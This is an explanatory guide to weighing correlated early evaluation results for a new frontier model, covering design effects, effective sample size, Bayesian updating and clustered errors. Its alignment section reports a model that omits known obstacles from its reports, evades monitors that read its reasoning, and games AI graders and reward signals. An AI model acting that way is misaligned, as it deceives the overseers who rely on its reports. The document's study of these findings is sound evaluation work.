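# How to interpret early, non-independent evaluation results for a new frontier model

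## What arrives first when a model is released, and why agreement can mislead

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that, at release, is at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Evaluation results for a new model include test scores, harmful behaviours that testers provoked, and reports that a search found nothing. In the first days, most of these results come from the developer or people working with it, and many rely on the same test questions, software or early copy of the model. Ten results that agree may therefore provide much less evidence than ten separate findings would.

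A reader of evaluation results usually wants to know a target quantity, such as how well the model would do a certain kind of work or how often it would cause harm in use. Each result is an imperfect measurement of that quantity.

### The order in which results appear

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the results followed roughly the usual order.

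The developer's own benchmark table comes first. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the rival developer Anthropic. The comparison with Fable is less even than it looks because, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the two models ran at differently named effort settings and were scored on different numbers of tasks. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Two of the other tests in the announcement, GDPval v2 and LifeVal, were OpenAI's own.

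The developer publishes a system card at about the same time as the table. This is a safety report describing the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's hub page, *Deployment safety*, collects the company's cards and later addenda, so a published card may not be final. A card can be less flattering than the announcement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi found in the new model's card slightly lower scores on one group of biological tests and an admission that the models had at first become easier to talk out of their refusals.

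The card also contains results from outside testers who had access before release. Some run benchmarks, and others do red-teaming, a deliberate search, by people or machines, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. This work can continue beyond a single launch. In 2025, OpenAI described a continuing collaboration in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had begun red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra did not all agree. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. On cyberattack skills, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's tests can detect differences between models. Its earlier *Assessing GPT-6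 Astra* reported that the average success rate on one suite rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

Public leaderboards, tables in which a benchmark's maintainers or a third party compare many models, fill in on launch day or soon after. Their figures depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on time or cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three different scores were reported for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports 62.7% on the standard harness, which clears the model's record of its own reasoning after every move, and 99.9% on a harness that keeps that record. Engadget's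 *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives 98.6%.

Outside evaluations that need more time come last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. It reports tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. A late result can thus still describe an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which may differ from the one the public uses.

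### Four causes of error

Any of these results can miss the target quantity, and it matters why, because the remedies differ.

Chance is the most familiar cause of error, and its effect shrinks with more runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

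Dependence between items is harder to see. Suppose a benchmark's author writes forty questions by changing the names and numbers in four templates. A model will get nearly all ten questions from a template right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it has mastered that template, so the forty answers provide much less information than answers to forty unrelated questions would. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an average. Adding questions helps little unless they come from new templates. AISI's twelve runs have the same weakness as a measure of success against company networks in general, because all twelve took place on one network.

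Shared bias is an error from a single cause that moves several results in the same direction, so adding more such results does not reduce it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an example from AISI's test, in which a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Two thousand further runs on that router would have had the same advantage. The flaw distorts the comparison between models less than the absolute finding, at least if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, because an advantage common to all the models largely cancels out. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give a starker case from a harness they built, in which a mismatch between two parts of the software silently recorded every script failure as a success,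 and their routine software tests did not catch it.

Even accurate measurements give a distorted picture when people choose which ones to report based partly on the results. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AISI network in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, while Help Net Security gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168. The smaller figures presumably come from one fast run. Both reports can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will overestimate the model's usual speed by a factor of about three. The same distortion occurs when a developer fills its announcement with the benchmarks on which its model set a record.

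### Independence given the truth

People often say that two results are independent when they mean that different organisations produced them. For weighing evidence the word needs a narrower meaning. Write θ for the true value of the target quantity and x₁, x₂ and so on for the results, each of which is the truth plus an error:

xᵢ = θ + eᵢ

Two results are independent given the truth if, once θ is fixed, knowing the first result's error e₁ would not help anyone guess the second's error e₂.

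Two accurate thermometers in a 27-degree room both read about 27 because the room is that warm, and their small errors are unrelated. Two thermometers from a batch whose scale the factory printed three degrees too high also both read about 27, but in a 24-degree room. Since the readings are the same, telling the cases apart requires finding out how the thermometers were made or comparing them with one from another factory.

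So agreement between results is no sign of dependence. If a model really is good at attacking networks, sound tests by Irregular and by AISI should both produce high scores. Across a leaderboard, scores on two benchmarks usually rise and fall together because stronger models do better on both. That correlation mostly reflects real differences between models, so using it as a measure of shared error would discount both benchmarks for correctly measuring those differences.

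Errors are correlated across evaluations that share the same questions, grader, harness or checkpoint. Language models are commonly used to grade open-ended answers. Gilda and Gilda argue that three ratings from judges in one model family are not independent evidence, because the judges share training data and failure modes, yet the usual averaging treats the ratings as if they were independent. Their position paper includes no large-scale tests, but the reasoning still holds for graders that share a bias, such as one toward long, polished answers.

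### What ten related results are worth

Let each of n results have an error with variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

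As results accumulate, the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks but the term ρ does not. Each error can be split into a part common to all the results, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that result, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the specific part.

The mean of n independent results has variance σ²/n. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent results that would be as precise as the dependent ones at hand, so one sets σ²/n_eff equal to the variance above and solves:

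n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, ten results provide as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, since n_eff = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.3, so any number of results with this correlation provides less information than four independent ones.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 results | 5 results | 10 results | 100 results | Limit 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
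| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

If a single result is typically off by 4 points, the mean of ten results with independent errors is typically off by 1.3 points. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the mean of ten is typically off by 2.4 points, and adding more results can't reduce that below about 2.2.

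The formula assumes that every result has the same variance and every pair of results has the same correlation, ρ. If some pairs share much more than others, a full table of covariances has to replace the single ρ. The value of ρ is usually a judgement about how much of the evaluation setup the results share, and 0.3 here is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the shared error is equally likely to raise or lower the results. When the direction is known, as with AISI's router, which made the task easier, the reader should shift the estimate as well as widen the uncertainty. The formula doesn't account for selection either. If someone picked ten results because they were high, their mean is too high, whatever the value of n_eff.

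### Moving a belief by the right amount

Precision still has to turn into a change of mind. The standard tool is Bayes' rule in the form of odds. Prior odds state how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the result comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and it multiplies the prior odds. Suppose that a reader gives odds of 1 to 4 that a new model has some capability, and then sees a test score three times as probable if the model has it as if it does not:

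Before: odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.
After: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 43%.

An impressive-sounding result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. The likelihood ratio for a harm rate of once in 1,000 prompts versus once in 2,000 is 0.77, so a reader who began at 50% for the higher rate should end at about 44%.

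Multiplying likelihood ratios from several results is valid only if the results are independent given the truth, and early results about a new model seldom are. Suppose nine more test scores arrive, all equal to the first and each with a ratio of 3 on its own. A reader who multiplies all ten counts the shared evidence repeatedly, gets a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and ends up more than 99.99% sure. If the errors follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ = 0.3, the right factor is 3 to the power n_eff, 3^2.7, which is about 19. The odds become roughly 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Even with an endless number of such scores, the probability would rise only to about 91%.

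The opposite mistake is to dismiss results merely because they are related. A reader who counts all ten scores as one because they come from one harness stays at 43%, and one who throws them all out for that reason stays at 20%. Both have discarded real information. Gilda and Gilda come close to this mistake when they recommend, for safety-critical decisions, capping the reliability of a combined assessment at that of its weakest part. The rule makes sense when every part has to hold, as when an answer must be both true and safe, and they accept other ways of combining evidence when failures are independent. But the rule is wrong for several measurements of one quantity, because a weak extra result cannot make a strong one less reliable when the reader can simply ignore it.

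AISI's December result is not fully independent of OpenAI's own figures, because OpenAI supplied the model for both, and AISI tested a checkpoint from before the release. But AISI built the test network with an outside security company, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI judged success by whether the model recovered a particular administrator's password hash, which leaves little room for lenient grading. The result's errors should overlap only partly with those in OpenAI's benchmark table, so it is stronger evidence than another row in that table would be.

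## Record where each early result comes from and what it shares with the others

Two results share an error only if the testers produced them in partly the same way. A reader therefore records how each result was produced, using a table with one row per result. Before filling in the first row, the reader writes down the target quantity, because it determines which details matter.

### Name the target quantity

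A usable target question specifies the model version, safeguards, task and measure of success. For example, "How often would the version of GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT finish a week-long coding project without a person stepping in?" is specific enough to show how far a given test is from answering it, while "Is GPT-6.2 Astra good at coding?" is too vague.

A score's label is a poor guide to what it measures. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate is how often the model guesses when it does not know the correct answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. If the model knew the answers to half of all questions, about 30% of its replies would be wrong guesses (0.59 × 0.5).

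AISI tested the model on its simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the cyber safeguards off, so the result mainly concerns what an attacker who got round them could do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits.

### What goes into each row

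**One party can run a test, another can pay for it, and a third can choose to publish it**, even within one document. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The system card also covers a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using three harmless stand-in organisms. The two tests need separate rows because different organizations ran them, although OpenAI published both.

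Funding is worth recording even when it looks harmless. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety problems, says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions.

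**Date and version.** Both documents and benchmarks can change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, and thezvi noticed that on launch day OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model 61 in September on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, with five of its nine parts new or upgraded, and the same model scored 57. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on version 5. Comparing that with the September score suggests a gain of one point, but the gain on the same version of the index is five points.

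**Checkpoint and access.** In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned assignments. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation, but later reports can test it. Ten days after launch, thezvi still found most reactions negative, which suggests that the late changes did not remove the problem, although he quotes one user who found the model nearly unusable until an update improved it. Favourable results may also come from an earlier version. Artificial Analysis published its scores on release day, so it presumably tested the model before then.

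**Safeguards.** The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes GDPx, a benchmark of difficult professional and scientific tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that safety classifiers, which block risky requests, lower the overall scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best on the biology tasks, which they think is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more often. Without a note on safeguards, a reader would credit Google's model with greater skill at biology. A second GDPx leaderboard leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but it also switches to partial credit, so comparing the two leaderboards does not isolate the effect of the classifiers.

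It helps to check whether both models in a comparison ran under the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence gives that condition only for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra ran with its safeguards on, the difference would partly reflect them.

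**Harness and effort setting.** Most frontier models let users choose how much computation to spend on a task. On version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum, which cost ten times as much. The gaps between leading models are much smaller. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 to 62, but thezvi notes that Fable also scores 62 at the next lower effort setting.

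**Items and grader.** Item counts let a reader work out how much a known flaw could matter. Take the nine tasks missing from Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam. Let s be Fable's average on the other 113 and k its average on those nine. Including them would change Fable's score by:

9(k − s) / 122

If Fable's average were 50%, the nine missing tasks could change it by at most 3.7 points either way, which is less than Astra's lead of 5.5 points. They could reverse the result only if Fable's average were below about 25% and it did almost perfectly on all nine.

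The row also includes the grader (a person, another AI model or an automatic check) and the rule for scoring partial success. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark by the company Cognition, for example, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, however good the rest is.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two harnesses it had used for GPT-6 Astra in September. One is the standard harness, and the other is a "provider adapter" that uses features of OpenAI's software to keep the model's record of its reasoning. Thezvi quotes the November figures.

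| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 54.9% | 98.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 29.7 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness. It beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve. The adapter also hides most of the difference between Astra and the cheaper Sol, which shrinks from 15.4 points to 1.8. Running GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24,200 with the standard harness and $4,100 with the adapter.

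The standard harness is better for comparing OpenAI's model with a rival's, because it tests both the same way. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer whose software also keeps the model's reasoning from step to step. Comparing September's 62.7% with November's 100% gives a gain of 37.3 points, about five times the like-for-like figure.

The 70.3% and the 100% are two measurements of one model under different conditions, so neither confirms the other. Each gets its own row, with a note that both come from the same model and benchmark.

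### The table for GPT-6.2 Astra's first two weeks

OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026. The table below covers the main results up to 1 December. A question mark stands for a detail to look up or ask the tester about before relying on the row.

| Result | Who ran it; who paid | Date; where to read it | Version and safeguards | Harness and effort | Items and grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
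| Agents' Last Exam: 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, which also chose the charts | 17 Nov; OpenAI, IBTimes UK | ? | Astra at "xhigh", Fable at maximum | 122 tasks, 113 for Fable; partial credit |
| Intelligence Index: 62, Fable 5.2 65 | Artificial Analysis; payer ? | 17 Nov; Artificial Analysis | Presumably pre-release; safeguards ? | Maximum effort; the company's own harness for some parts | Nine benchmarks; 60% of the weight on private questions or answers |
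| Epoch Capabilities Index: level with Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI, a research institute; payer ? | By 27 Nov; thezvi | ? | ? | Many benchmarks on one scale |
| ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% | ARC Prize; payer ? | By 27 Nov; thezvi | ? | Standard | Game-like environments |
| ARC-AGI-3: 100% | ARC Prize; payer ? | By 27 Nov; thezvi | ? | Provider adapter, maximum effort | The same benchmark |
| GDPx: 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4% | SemiAnalysis; payer ? | 26 Nov; Kan and colleagues | Presumably public; classifiers on | ? | 206 tasks from 14 partners; all-or-nothing in law and finance |
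| Reward hacking: 0.8%, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gray Swan, from its own funds | ?; UA.News, from TechCrunch | ? | ? | 25 scenarios; grader ? |
| "No one on our team loved" it | Staff of Every, a technology publisher | By 27 Nov; thezvi | Early access, perhaps an older checkpoint | ? | Everyday coding, writing and design; staff judgement |
| Biology: large improvements | Sequitur Research; OpenAI published | 17 Nov; thezvi, Turner | Presumably pre-release; safeguards ? | Simulated laboratory | Includes work on three stand-in organisms; grader ? |
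| Zero Energy: 12 of 12 runs | AISI, a government body | 1 Dec; AISI, Engadget | Pre-release; cyber safeguards off | ? | One network; recovery of a password hash |

### Group the rows that share a cause

Repeats are the easiest to deal with, because they should not have their own row in the table. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) restates OpenAI's announcement, IBTimes UK covers the same charts, and Keverenge repeats OpenAI's claim about the cost per task. A search will return all of these, but they rely on the same set of measurements. Thezvi's post relays findings from Artificial Analysis, Epoch, ARC Prize, SemiAnalysis and Every, so a reader who adds it as a sixth source counts those findings twice. His own experience with the model is separate evidence. Re-reports are still useful for details such as the effort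 settings in IBTimes UK, but they can introduce copying errors, so the table records where to read each figure.

Shared questions are harder to spot. According to thezvi, OpenAI's benchmark charts covered nine tests, including the Artificial Analysis index. Three of the others also count toward that index: FrontierCode 2.0 (15% of the weight), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) and AutomationBench (5%, in Artificial Analysis' own version). So about a third of the index comes from tests that OpenAI also charted separately. A faulty question in FrontierCode could raise or lower both the FrontierCode score and the index, so agreement between the index and those three charts is weaker confirmation than it appears.

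Two indexes can also share a method. OpenAI's system card includes the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A weakness in how Epoch combines scores could carry over to OpenAI's version, even if the two shared no benchmarks.

The coding results have less in common. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index, which is separate from the Intelligence Index. SemiAnalysis called the model bad at software engineering, and Every's staff found that it stopped too soon when building a program from start to finish. These testers used different tasks and judging methods. An old checkpoint might explain Every's experience, but SemiAnalysis published nine days after the release and had presumably tested the public version.

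The three results could still share one cause, a fault in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. Artificial Analysis ran its coding test in Codex, and SemiAnalysis and Every may have done the same. Finding out which harness those two used would therefore do more to confirm or rule out this cause than running a fourth coding test in Codex.

A shared factor matters only if it could distort the answer to the reader's question. As with AISI's misconfigured router, an easy set of questions does little harm to a comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, unless one of them scored near the maximum. A mismatch in harness, effort or benchmark version does much more harm. For someone who wants to know how well the model would do a particular job, the easy questions matter more than the mismatch.

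Safeguards also affect what a result is evidence for. Results from the public version with its filters on are the best evidence of the harm ordinary users might encounter. A refusal provides little evidence about the model's underlying ability, so tests with the filters off are more useful for assessing it. A row may be strong evidence for one of these questions and almost none for the other, so a single "reliability" score for each row would be misleading.

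### Why the results disagree on alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The early results on it point in different directions.

On the alignment tasks in GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best of 9.3% by Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by thezvi, traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Gray Swan found the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting gaps in a test to score well without doing the assigned work). But OpenAI's system card rated the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and reported that it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi called the model "pretty misaligned".

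Most of this disagreement is only apparent, because the tests measured different behaviours. A model can be careful with patient records and still give a misleading account of a failed task. An average of the results would describe neither behaviour, so the reader should treat the results as measurements of separate quantities.

The favourable figures also rest on small samples. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, so if the domains are of similar size, the alignment score comes from about 19 tasks. Gray Swan's 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario, so it must come from repeated runs or fractional scores. Repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios give little evidence about situations that those scenarios leave out.

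One real conflict is between Thezvi and Gray Swan. Thezvi complains that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. Gray Swan's result seems to show the opposite. Thezvi relies on his own impressions and the user reports he collected, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test. But if an AI model graded Gray Swan's scenarios, the behaviour he describes could have produced the low rate. The first missing detail to look up for Gray Swan's row is therefore who or what graded the scenarios.

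### Most models have a much shorter table

GPT-6.2 Astra had at least half a dozen outside testers within two weeks, which is very unusual. In the Evaluation Cards study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In another study, only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, included any third-party evaluation.

These figures mean that a reader can seldom check one party's score against another's on the same test, not that the scores are wrong. Without that comparison, the reader has no direct way to see an error specific to whoever ran the test. The remaining option is to check the test conditions, and an outsider who knows the harness, effort setting and items can often repeat part of the test.

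Some details will stay unknown, so it helps to calculate the effective sample size with both a low and a high guess at the error correlation. If the reader would make the same decision either way, the missing details aren't worth finding.

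## Work out how much information one benchmark score contains

A benchmark score usually provides less evidence than its question count suggests, because questions often come in related groups, such as variants of one template, several questions about one passage, or tasks from one software project.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that someone could have written. Readers usually want to know the model's average score over that larger set, and the benchmark score differs from it by chance. If a reader cares only about these exact questions, the remaining chance error comes from variation in the model's answers between attempts.

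### From the number of questions to the effective sample size

Suppose a benchmark has N questions in G unrelated groups of m questions each. Let σ² be the variance of the score on a single question, and ρ the correlation between two questions in the same group (the intraclass correlation). By the formula for the mean of related results, the average score of one group has variance:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

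Averaging over G unrelated groups divides this by G. Since Gm = N, the variance of the whole score is:

Var(score) = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/N is the variance that N unrelated questions would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, so the effective sample size is:

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If the number of groups stays fixed while their size grows, n_eff approaches G/ρ, so ten groups with ρ = 0.5 can never provide more information than 20 unrelated questions. Even a small correlation can produce a large design effect when groups are large. With ρ = 0.05 and groups of 100, the design effect is almost 6. The same arithmetic applies to red-team prompts that testers wrote as variants of a few attacks.

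Anyone who has the result for each question can calculate the error without guessing ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model scores above s̄ on both questions, or below it on both, the pair adds to the error.

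If a model gets every question right on two of the four templates described earlier and every question wrong on the other two, it scores 50% on the forty questions. The ordinary standard error is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points. Each template's ten questions form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes 0.25, so clustering adds 360 × 0.25/1,600 = 0.056 to the variance. The clustered standard error is therefore 25 points, the same as for four unrelated questions.

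On real benchmarks, the correction ranges from small to large. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. A score from DROP's 9,622 questions is therefore about as precise as one from 1,030 unrelated questions.

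*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) links Miller's formula to a random-effects model, in which each group shifts the scores of all its questions by the same amount. The two methods agree when the correlation is the same in every group. But the random-effects model can fail without warning. In an early version of the paper's simulation, the fitting software estimated the group effect at zero even though the simulated data contained groups.

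### Average repeated attempts before anything else

Testers often run a model several times on each question because its answers vary. Eight attempts at 100 questions give 800 results, but there are still only 100 questions. Miller advises averaging the attempts at each question and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval* that pooling all 800 results is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication.

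With K attempts per question, the variance of the score is:

[Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / N

Here x is the model's true success rate on a question, and σᵢ² is the variance between attempts at question i. More attempts per question shrink only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6. With 100 such questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one attempt each and 3.2 with eight, and it stays above 2.9 however many attempts are made. Treating the 800 results from eight attempts as independent would wrongly give 1.8.

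### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect predicts errors in practice. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school maths questions into templates and generates many versions of each. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 versions of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts per problem. Qiu then repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same but varying how many templates the problems came from.

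Because the average over the whole pool was known, Qiu could count how often a sample's ordinary 95% interval contained it.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the pool average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so a reader could not tell from them that those in the last row exclude the true value about half the time. Qiu notes that when a sample comes from ten templates, a ten-point difference between two models can be noise.

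The correlation between variants of a template was 0.74, estimated from templates that Qiu kept out of the test. For ten templates with ten variants each:

Design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66
n_eff = 100/7.66 ≈ 13

The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by √7.66, or 2.8, gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured. Writing more variants of each template would add little information, because ten templates with this correlation can never provide more information than 10/0.74, or 13.5, unrelated problems.

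The standard deviation in the table grows by a factor of 3.5 rather than 2.8 because the pool of templates was finite. In the check on held-out templates, a sample of 100 used 40 of the 85 available at one difficulty level and 30 of the 40 at another. Samples that use so much of a pool overlap heavily and differ less, which made the standard deviation for 100 templates unusually small. After Qiu accounted for this, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured one 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by as much as 16%. A reader who wants to correct a published interval should still widen it by a factor of 2.8, because neither that factor nor the ordinary standard error accounts for a finite pool.

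Widening the intervals in this way raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped samples. Estimating the error from the sample's own groups worked less well. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, which is similar to using a clustered standard error, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. In the second experiment, on software tasks, coverage was 53% with two groups and zero with one, because a single group provides no information about how much groups differ. AISI's twelve runs have the same limitation, since they were all on one network. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that clustered methods need about 50 groups.

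The design effect was less reliable for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Qiu suggests this may be because there was too little separate data to estimate ρ for this measure. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61, and a larger set of separate data raised coverage to 82%. An early version of the analysis made pass@16 look better, perhaps partly because templates derived from the same original question were on both sides of the split.

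A good fit also does not prove that shared templates or sources caused the extra variation. Qiu grouped the competition problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty. The formula predicted that samples from 12 of the 35 groups would vary 3.14 times as much as the baseline, and the measured figure was 2.87. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals worked well, with 99% coverage. The extra variation arose because some samples were harder than others. Before calculating ρ, one should therefore hold fixed whatever the benchmark's design holds fixed.

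### When the groups matter less, and when ρ can be borrowed

Qiu's second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 Python projects. Tasks from the same project have much less in common than variants of a template, with a median correlation of only about 0.04 across 129 AI systems with public results. For samples of 40 tasks, the standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points when Qiu drew the tasks at random and 9.0 when they came from two projects. The 40 tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 random ones.

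Over the full benchmark, even this correlation matters to a reader who wants to know about Python projects in general. Each project supplies about 42 tasks on average, so the design effect is about 2.5 and the 500 tasks give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The effective number is probably lower than 200, because a few large projects supply many of the tasks.

Developers seldom publish which questions a new model got right, so outsiders usually cannot calculate ρ for it, but they may be able to use a value from earlier models. This is because the correlation depends partly on the benchmark's design. Ten variants of a template require the same steps whichever model answers them, and a project with obscure code is likely to be hard for most systems. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much grouping would increase the spread of scores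 for the other 119. For samples from two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median, and using three systems was nearly as accurate as using ten.

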